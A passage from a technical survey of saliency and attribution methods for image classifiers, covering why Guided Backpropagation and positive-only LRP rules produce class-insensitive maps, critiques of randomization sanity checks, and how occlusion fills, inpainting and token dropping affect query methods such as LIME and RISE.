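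Wide coverage doesn't settle which rule is right for each operation. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the two terms. This conserves relevance, but it gives a term that pulls the sum down relevance of the same sign as one that pushes it up. Bach and colleagues used this kind of rule in 2015 as their example of a poor explanation. Transformers perform such an addition twice in every block, where they add the block's input back to its output.

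## Why many modified backward passes ignore the class being explained

If a map explains why a network chose "goldfish", it should change when someone scrambles the weights behind the "goldfish" score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases its parameter randomization test on this expectation. The tester computes a map for the trained network, replaces some of the learned weights with random numbers, computes the map again and measures how similar the two maps are. In the cascading version, the tester starts at the last layer and moves down until the whole network is random. The layer-by-layer version randomizes one layer and leaves the others trained.

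Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same even after all 17 blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the code that kept these maps identical when early layers changed, which explains part of the result. But in their own run, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomized the last layer, so the result holds for the layer that computes the class scores.

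In a gradient times input map of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had random weights, because multiplying by the image copies its structure into the map. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Taking absolute values before computing the correlation hid this change.

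In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, although this network had learned no real connection between shapes and labels. The researchers also found that an edge detector, an image filter with no neural network, produces pictures much like Guided Backpropagation's maps.

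### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained this resemblance in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, starting with a network with random weights.

For example, a patch of two pixels with values (2, 0) passes through four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively, so only their ReLUs are active. In the backward pass, each active filter multiplies its weights by the signal from the layer above and adds the result to the map. If both signals are 1, the sum is (2, 0), which is the original patch.

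With the true gradient, the signals in a random network have random signs. Signals of 1 and −1 would give (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so only filters that match the patch contribute to the map, each with a positive sign. With a few filters the result is rough, but with many the deviations average out and the sum points toward the patch. This happens whichever class score the backward pass starts from.

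Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Small filters are essential. When the researchers connected every unit to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Because DeconvNet ignores the forward values, all four filters in the example contribute. When their signals are equal, they sum to (0, 0), so the map of a random network is noise. Max-pooling changes this because the positions it selects mostly had a positive response. In the experiments, DeconvNet's map of a tabby cat was noise in a random three-layer network and became recognisable once the network had a max-pooling layer.

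Training makes the reconstruction partial because filters that have learned to detect edges hardly respond to flat areas, so these areas disappear from the map and the outlines remain. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected ones, the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

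They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. On average, the two gradient maps differed much more than the two maps from Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. Guided Backpropagation therefore reflects some of what the network has learned, namely which patches get through its convolutional filters, but it shows almost nothing about which class those patches support.

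### How positive-only rules lose the class

The z-plus rule, which passes on only positive shares of relevance, fails for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues write each layer's step as a multiplication by a matrix of shares, in which each column lists how one unit divides its relevance among the units below. The relevance at the pixels is then

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

where $v$ holds the class score for the explained class and zeros for all other classes. Under the z-plus rule, none of these matrices has a negative entry.

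Suppose a network has two units in every layer, and every layer has the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

One unit of relevance that starts at "cat" arrives one layer down as (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at "dog" arrives as (0.4, 0.6). The two columns differ by 0.3 in each entry. Every further layer multiplies this difference by 0.3, so after five layers it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024:

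$$Z^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.57247 & 0.57004 \\ 0.42753 & 0.42996 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both classes now give about 57 percent of the relevance to one pixel and 43 percent to the other. The columns become more alike because each layer replaces them with weighted averages of the previous columns, which lie between the columns being averaged. If a share were negative, a new column could fall outside that range.

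Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices tends to a matrix of rank 1 under fairly mild conditions. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^\top$, so that

$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The explained class affects only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which makes the whole map stronger or weaker. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so this difference disappears. The pattern $c$ still depends on the image, because the shares depend on the units' values in the forward pass. This helps explain why the maps look sensible.

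The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit, and it excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only when their units send relevance to no common input. This occurs in convolutional layers with 1 by 1 filters, where each position has its own inputs, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Wider filters overlap, so the collapse spreads across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

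The theorem concerns infinitely long products, so its relevance to real networks depends on how quickly the products converge. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16, and the columns of the product became identical to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

### Measurements on three networks

They then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Each result comes from 200 images.

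One experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The similarity was very close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example with z-plus on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The parameter randomization test divided the methods into the same two groups.

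The third experiment measured the collapse directly. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated each back through the network by the same rule, and computed the cosine similarity of the two results at each layer. If the product of matrices has rank 1, the results point the same way for any starting vectors. For most rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99.

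A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so this threshold alone would not prove that the maps are the same. With the z-plus rule, the median cosine was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, which corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree.

| Method | Does the map depend on the class? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | Yes | In ReLU networks, the same as gradient times input |
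| DeepLIFT | Yes | Mixes positive and negative contributions |
| Z-plus LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Hardly | Rank-1 theorem and measurements |
| LRP with alpha 2, beta 1 | Hardly | Measurements |
| PatternAttribution | Hardly, apart from occasional reversals of sign | Measurements and a partial explanation |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Hardly | Measurements and the analysis by Nie and colleagues |

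The alpha-beta results show that a few negative shares are not enough to preserve the class. With alpha 5 and beta 4, the collapse on VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier. The collapse remained considerable on ResNet-50.

DeepLIFT's positive and negative multipliers mix because a linear layer computes each positive multiplier from two sources: positive weights times the positive multipliers above, and negative weights times the negative multipliers above. Sixt and colleagues removed the second source and made the matching change for negative multipliers, which left two separate chains. One multiplies non-negative matrices and collapses in the usual way. The other multiplies matrices without positive entries, but the product of any two of these is non-negative, so it collapses too. For instance, negating every entry of the example matrix would only flip the signs of the five-layer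 result.

Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. Most ImageNet pictures show a single labelled object, so a map that marks the most prominent object will usually look right. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) splits a trained ReLU network into two networks without negative weights, the difference of whose outputs is the original class score, and applies the epsilon rule to them. Randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the pixel ranking almost perfectly correlated with the original, although SSIM fell to about 0.5. Yet the method hit the object in 82 to 87 percent of cases in the pointing game, compared with 73 percent for DeepLIFT.

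Zimmermann and Loho argue that these methods ignore the class because very large values build up in the backward pass. The rank-1 theorem offers a more direct explanation. When weights and activations are all non-negative, every share is positive and the epsilon rule is nearly the same as z-plus.

### Mixed rules and contrastive maps

Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers makes the map respond to the last layers of VGG-16. The relevance that leaves the fully connected layers still depends on the class, but the convolutional layers then reduce it to little more than one number per region. Changing the class can therefore make a region brighter or darker without changing which details stand out inside it.

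This may be enough to tell a cat on the left from a dog on the right. It helps less on ResNet-50 because that network has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step below it sends the same signal to every position. The remaining convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, which a few 3 by 3 filters cover completely, so the collapse is considerable across the whole image.

Contrastive LRP, from 2018, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the explained class. In the two-class example, the result for "cat" after five layers is (0.0024, −0.0024). The method sets the negative entry to zero, so the rescaled map highlights only the first pixel for "cat" and, by the same steps, only the second for "dog". The subtraction thus recovers real information about the class, but the difference it uses has shrunk by a factor of about 400, which the rescaled map doesn't show.

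Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts earlier, in the last layer. There it computes a second set of shares with the signs of the weights reversed, subtracts them from the ordinary shares, and then continues with the z-plus rule. Starting the example with (1, −1) again gives (0.0024, −0.0024) after five layers. Sixt and colleagues accept that both methods increase class sensitivity, but neither removes the collapse, and they expect Contrastive Excitation Backprop to fail if additional fully connected layers follow.

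### Is the randomization test fair?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests of attribution methods. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how much the class probability fell, using three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The probability fell much more when the regions were chosen by Guided Backpropagation or several LRP variants than when they were chosen by the gradient or gradient times input. The randomization test ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order.

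Part of the reason lies in how SSIM measures similarity. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance near zero, so they get a similarity near zero, which is the best possible result in the randomization test. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, and this improves their scores.

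Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should not change completely when weights are randomized. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of later weights can make the network respond to it, so its score should stay low. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. Their theorem shows that, given that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3 percent chance of contributing more. In a network with skip connections, randomizing a single layer may barely affect the class scores, and then the map should barely change either.

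These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect. But these reasons do not explain the results for two classes, where only the starting class changes and the network and image stay the same. Faithful maps for "dog" and "cat" may well share some features, but nearly identical maps for randomly chosen classes are much harder to defend.

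*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changes the test. It uses pictures that combine two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed, because it marked the object each network had learned to use and its maps differed from those of a random network. This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, since the two networks have different convolutional filters. The result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one network.

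*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the finding on DeepLIFT, which was sensitive to randomization, as were all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a variant of the test that randomizes ten layers chosen at random instead of working strictly from the top down. It scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, which correctly treats a reversal of sign as no real change. However, a method that produced pure noise would still get the best score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient.

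### Maps that align with the image

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) try to explain with one mechanism why these maps do well in tests that hide parts of the image but badly in tests that randomize the model's weights. They define alignment as the cosine between the map and the image, and argue that discarding negative signals increases alignment.

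If two active ReLUs with values 2 and 3 receive signals of −1 and 5, and the layer has no biases, the inner product between the signal passed down and the values of the layer below is $-1 \times 2 + 5 \times 3 = 13$. Discarding the negative signal raises it to 15. When many layers do this in turn, the signal comes to resemble the activations at each layer and finally the image. This also happens with random weights, because the backward pass discards negative signals whatever the weights are.

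In this account, pixels with high attribution scores feed many active units. Hiding these pixels disrupts those units and usually lowers the class score, so the map does well in occlusion tests even though it would look much the same for another class. This explanation is plausible and applies to Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad as well as z-plus, whereas the rank-1 theorem applies only to rules with non-negative matrices.

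Zheng and colleagues also dispute the earlier explanations. They report that on VGG-16, signals started from the smallest active units in a high layer produced much the same map as signals started from the largest, so the large activations that Binder and colleagues point to cannot be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues have weaker evidence against the rank-1 theorem. They deleted most of the weights in the top layers, keeping only 0.25 percent of the inputs in the linear layer. The maps changed markedly, and they concluded that the maps depend on these weights. However, such severe deletion can easily produce zero or orthogonal columns, which the theorem explicitly excludes.

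More importantly, under the alignment account the maps are still insensitive to the class, but they show what image information the network uses. They could still be useful for checking, for example, whether a network discards the background, but they would not explain why it answered "cat" when the picture also shows a dog.

### Do transformer rules have the same problem?

The basic and epsilon rules allow negative shares, so the rank-1 theorem does not apply to CP-LRP with these rules or to the closely related DAVE. The addition rule in DynamicLRP gives only positive shares, but it splits each unit's relevance between two sources without mixing in relevance from other units, so it can't cause the collapse by itself.

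The gamma rule, which AttnLRP uses to reduce noise in vision transformers, is the main concern because it approaches z-plus as gamma grows. For the earlier unit with contributions of 3 and −2, raising gamma from 0.25 to 10 changes the shares from 2.14 and −1.14 to 1.06 and −0.06. Raising gamma to get a cleaner map therefore also brings the rule closer to one that ignores the class.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) prove in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that the size of alpha-beta relevance has bounds that don't depend on the size of the weights. They offer this as the reason for its low sensitivity to randomization. This can only be part of the explanation, since a bound on the size of the scores does not determine which pixels get them.

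Skip connections slow the collapse but don't necessarily prevent it. If half of the relevance bypasses each layer in the two-class example, the difference between the columns is multiplied by 0.65 at each layer instead of 0.3. The difference is still 0.12 after five layers, but about 0.00003 after 24, the number of skip connections in the standard ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 has skip connections, and z-plus still collapsed on it.

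Sixt and colleagues, Binder and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all ran their experiments on convolutional networks, so users need to measure how far a particular mixture of rules on a transformer has moved toward this state. They can check by computing signed maps for two different classes on the same image, ideally one that contains both objects. This takes only one extra backward pass and no random weights. If the two maps are nearly identical, they cannot explain why the network preferred one class to the other.

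## How to remove part of an image

Query methods, mask optimization and most tests of attribution maps compare a network's output with and without some part of the image. The network needs a value for every pixel, so the removed pixels must be given replacement values, called the fill. The choice of fill can determine which pixels appear important.

### Constant colour, noise and blur

Fong and Vedaldi gave formulas for three common fills. Let $x(u)$ be the value of pixel $u$ and $m(u)$ its mask value, with 1 for kept and 0 for removed. The altered image is then

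$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}\quad & m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu \\
\text{noise:}\quad & m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u) \\
\text{blur:}\quad & \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u))
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mu$ is an average colour, $\eta(u)$ is a random value drawn separately for each pixel, and $g_\sigma$ is a Gaussian weighting with standard deviation $\sigma$. Fong and Vedaldi set $\sigma_0$ to 10 pixels. A mask value of 0.5 mixes the pixel equally with the average colour or the noise, or blurs it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

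The blur formula printed in their 2017 paper has $\sigma_0 m(u)$ instead, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps. This contradicts the other two formulas and the paper's objective, so it is probably a misprint. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) uses a simpler version that mixes the image with one fully blurred copy.

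All three fills can change the output by making the image look strange. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out random regions of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Filling the same regions with realistic content instead gave a probability of 0.90, so the grey had caused the drop.

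Replacing part of an image with noise can mislead in the same way. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph that a network classified as a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, with probability 0.44. Noise over part of the bird lowered this to 0.19, but noise over part of the background lowered it to 0.16. A method that scores regions by the drop in probability would therefore rank that part of the background above that part of the bird.

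When part of an image is masked, the network's wrong predictions are often classes that resemble the mask. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what the photograph showed.

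Filling a region with a constant colour can understate its importance when the colour resembles what it replaces. Grey pixels over a grey elephant barely change the picture, so the elephant gets a low score however much the network relies on it. Choosing the colour to suit the image doesn't always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested eight rules for choosing the colour on a picture of a band-aid, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring regions. The band-aid did not rank as the most important region under any of them. The outline of a filled region can also reveal the object, so *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) uses a noisy fill that is harder to tell from original pixels.

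A mask search can exploit sharp edges to fool the network. Blur creates fewer of them, but it preserves colour and layout. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 correctly classified photographs, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance. In another 1,000 photographs, they blurred the bird or replaced it with grey or noise. A different network, Inception v3, still correctly classified 26.4 percent of the blurred birds, 13.3 percent of the grey ones and 4.4 percent of those replaced by noise. The low figure for noise doesn't prove that noise is the best fill, because the noise itself may have confused the network.

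### How the fill changes the ranking

Jain and colleagues measured how the fill colour affects LIME, a query method that divides the image into regions, removes random sets of them and fits a linear model to the outputs. Each region's score is its coefficient in the linear model. They computed LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

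The fill also affects tests that compare attribution methods. In the deletion test, the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, and a map scores better if the class score falls quickly. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images, and the ranking of methods changed greatly with the fill. The ranking was similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

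The linear classifier from the first section, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$, shows that the measured effect of removing a pixel depends on how it is removed. For the image (0, 1, 1), setting each pixel to zero in turn changes the score by 0, −1 and 2. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel in turn changes it by 1.5, 0.5 and −1 on average. The first pixel has no effect when set to zero, but the largest average effect when noise is added.

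Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input and RISE are optimal in the deletion test when removed pixels are set to zero, while the gradient map is optimal when noise is added to them instead. A deletion score therefore partly measures whether a method and the test remove pixels in the same way.

They also looked for a fill that removes information without making the image unusual. They measured how far the class scores fell and how far the network's internal features moved from those of ordinary images. Fills that removed more information also moved the features further, even when the fill was realistic generated content. They improved this trade-off by generating a fill image that brings the features just before the output layer close to zero. This image must be computed separately for each network.

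### Generated fills and FIDO

A more principled aim is to find what the network would predict if the removed region were unknown. This means averaging its output over everything that could plausibly be there:

$$P(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x \sim p(\hat x \mid x_{\text{kept}})}\big[P(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}, \hat x)\big]$$

An inpainting model, a network trained to fill holes in photographs, can supply the plausible content $\hat x$. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined such a model with a mask search in a method called FIDO. An inpainting model has to know exactly which pixels are missing, so FIDO learns a probability $\theta_u$ of keeping each pixel instead of a fractional mask:

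1. Start every probability at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks $z$ in which each pixel is kept (1) or removed (0) according to its probability.
3. Fill the removed pixels with the inpainting model and run the classifier on the results.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, using a smooth approximation to the random draws, and repeat from step 2.

For preservation, the search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\big[-s_c(z \odot x + (1-z)\odot \hat x) + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big], \qquad s_c = \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$$

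The second term penalises every kept pixel. (The published formula penalises removed pixels, which conflicts with the paper's definition of the mask.) After 300 batches, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities serve as the attribution map.

Chang and colleagues used the saliency metric to compare fills on 50,000 ImageNet images. To compute it, they cropped each image to the marked area, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and the classifier is still confident. FIDO scored 0.84 with an average colour, 0.77 with blur and −0.02 with inpainting.

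However, when Chang and colleagues drew boxes around the marked pixels to locate the object, inpainting gave the highest error of any fill, 57 percent, compared with 47 percent for a fixed box in the centre of every image. They had expected a poor match because FIDO marks small areas that are enough for the classifier, while the hand-drawn reference boxes cover whole objects.

Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting model to three existing methods and tested each on 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The sliding patch covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in probability. Their mask search starts with every pixel kept and removes a few at a time until the class probability falls to chance. Lower numbers are better in every column:

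| Method | Fill | Localization error | Deletion score | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| Sliding patch | Inpainting | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.312 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| LIME | Inpainting | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Mask search | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Mask search | Inpainting | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.054 |

Inpainting helped every method on every measure, though often only slightly. The deletion results are the most convincing, because that test filled removed pixels with grey and so should have favoured the grey versions. Inpainting barely changed the localization error of the mask search. Most of the improvement over Fong and Vedaldi's original search, which had an error of 29.4 percent, came from redesigning the search.

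FIDO did worse than the inpainting mask search on all three measures. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this to its preservation objective, which requires the inpainting model to generate a background around an isolated object. In their examples with birds, the model added feathers and beaks to the background. Chang and colleagues had chosen preservation because deletion gave them more artifacts, since a mask can lower the probability of one class by raising that of any of the other 999. Both concerns are reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show which objective is better because the two methods also search differently.

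Lindl and colleagues tested whether a better inpainting model improves LIME. They first measured how closely the altered images resembled real photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal features. Lower scores mean more realistic images. The newer model, LaMa, scored 6.7, and filling each region with its average colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, the model that Agarwal and Nguyen used, scored 56.5, so an inpainting model does not necessarily produce more realistic images than a plain colour.

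On 100 images, the average saliency metric was −1.82 for the best LaMa version, −1.74 for the best DeepFill version and −1.63 for ordinary LIME. Scores varied between images by much more than these differences, so the advantage of inpainting is modest. A map took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 seconds without inpainting.

Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME maps more consistent when they drew new random samples, but Lindl and colleagues found that ordinary LIME was the most consistent. One likely reason is that Lindl and colleagues compared inpainting with filling each region with its average colour, which is a milder change than filling it with uniform grey. They also point out that the inpainted content of a region depends on which other regions are missing, which adds variation.

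### When the fill restores the evidence

An inpainting model can restore the object that the mask was meant to remove. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, and LaMa reconstructed them from slivers of fruit left at the edge of the mask. Extending the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. But wider masks also cover parts of neighbouring regions, and on average 3 extra pixels gave better maps than 8.

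Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, object that even when no slivers remain, generated content is strongly correlated with the original. Replacing a region that matters may therefore hardly change the output, and the attribution then understates the region's importance. They propose fills called knockoffs, designed to be as uncorrelated as possible with the original pixels while keeping the image typical of the data. They tested knockoffs only on handwritten digits, so it is unclear how well they work on photographs.

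Yi and colleagues accept that predictable pixels get low scores, because they think a patch deserves a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. Single pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, so Yi and colleagues remove patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead and average the output over several generated versions of each patch.

This definition is consistent, but it changes what the map measures. Suppose a network relies on both ears of a dog, and an inpainting model can reconstruct either ear from the other. Removing one ear at a time gives each a low score, because each adds little information to the rest of the image. Removing both together would reveal their importance, so the objection is most serious for methods that remove one small patch at a time.

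*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a stronger generator, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, to replace the highest-scoring parts of an image with content from the classifier's second most likely class. The model handles scattered single pixels badly, so the test replaces whole patches. It also replaces no more than half of the image, because beyond that the model often just adds another object.

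### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill. Its attention layers can average over any number of tokens, so the software can delete the tokens of the removed patches before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their position information, and their attention weights still add up to one. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters need a value at every position.

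Jain and colleagues removed image patches by blacking them out for ResNet-50 and by dropping their tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Depending on which patches they removed from an image of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across 10,000 images, ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, while ViT-S's predictions often stayed the same after much of the image was removed.

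They then removed the regions that LIME ranked highest. On ResNet-50, removing regions according to the network's own LIME maps changed the predictions about as quickly as using random maps. On ViT-S, using the network's own maps changed the predictions fastest, while using random maps or those made for ResNet-50 had little effect. This is good evidence that the ViT-S maps reflect that particular network, although the test favours the maps because it removed patches in the same way as LIME had. LIME also gave identical maps for all eight fill colours on ViT-S, but only because dropping tokens uses no colour.

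Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out largely fixed its problem. But the resulting maps explain the retrained network, which may use different evidence than the original network does.

Dropping tokens is also simple. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards one token at a time and scores it by the change in the prediction. But dropping tokens can only remove whole patches. Each token is either present or absent, so a gradient search can't use fractional mask values directly. Swin also needs a complete grid of tokens because it merges neighbouring ones.

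Making a vision transformer's attention ignore the removed patches does not always eliminate the bias that masking introduces. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied ViT-B/16 on medical images in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias as the divergence between the predicted class frequencies on masked and complete images. On one collection, it was 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when the network's attention ignored the removed patches. Retraining on masked images reduced it to 0.027 or less on all three collections they tested.

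They also tried a correction that takes much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear formula to its class scores, fitted so that the predictions for masked images match those for the complete ones. This lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, and on brain scans the regions that LIME ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction. However, matching class frequencies doesn't guarantee that individual predictions are right, and the fitting rewards the original prediction even when the mask has removed the evidence for it.

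## Querying the network with altered images

Query methods differ in which parts of the image each altered copy leaves out and in how they turn the outputs into scores. The older methods are still in use. The query methods in the 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues were occlusion, LIME and RISE, which date from 2013 to 2018. Some recent variants keep these algorithms and change only how they remove a region, such as by dropping a transformer's tokens or using a newer inpainting model. Every method below depends on how it removes regions, and the worked examples assume a fill that removes the evidence completely.

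### Occlusion

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) tests whether a network recognises an object or only its surroundings by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Strong activity inside the network is therefore not a reliable guide to what determines the output.

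*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sets out the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the class probability $p$.
2. Cover one square, run the network again and record the new probability $p'$.
3. Add the relative drop, $1 - p'/p$, to every pixel under the square.
4. Move the square and repeat from step 2. At the end, divide the map by the sum of its values.

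The number of queries depends on the step size. Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64 by 64 pixel square 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries. Moving the square one pixel at a time would take almost 26,000 queries.

Step 3 can use other measures of the drop. Subtraction gives 0.10 for both a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and a fall from 0.11 to 0.01, although the second nearly eliminates the class. Yi and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 0.12 for the first and 2.40 for the second. Their map also has both positive and negative scores. When a network mistook a parachute for a balloon, the orange fabric scored positive and the ropes scored negative, because balloons don't have such ropes. Averaging the log ratio over all classes, weighted by their original probabilities, gives another map of how informative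 each region is overall, rather than for one class.

The size of the square changes the map considerably, and no single size suits every object. Ancona and colleagues found that the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. If a network can recognise an object 30 pixels wide from either half, a 10-pixel square never hides enough to lower the score, so the object doesn't appear on the map. A 90-pixel square hides the object even when the square's centre is well outside the object, so part of the background also gets high values on the map.

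A related problem arises when the same evidence appears in separate places. Suppose a picture shows two goldfish, and the class score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either fish leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both fish a score of 0, although the network relies only on them. Trying every combination of regions isn't practical. An image divided into 49 regions has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, and nobody knows in advance how many regions carry the same evidence. The methods that followed therefore hide many regions at once, in random combinations.

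### RISE

RISE makes its random masks in three steps:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, in which each cell is 1 with probability $p = 1/2$.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation, which turns the sharp edges into gradual ones.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for starting from a coarse grid. Switching single pixels on and off can change the output erratically, and there would be too many possible masks for any practical sample to represent.

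The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the masks $M$ that keep it. With $N$ masks, RISE estimates this as

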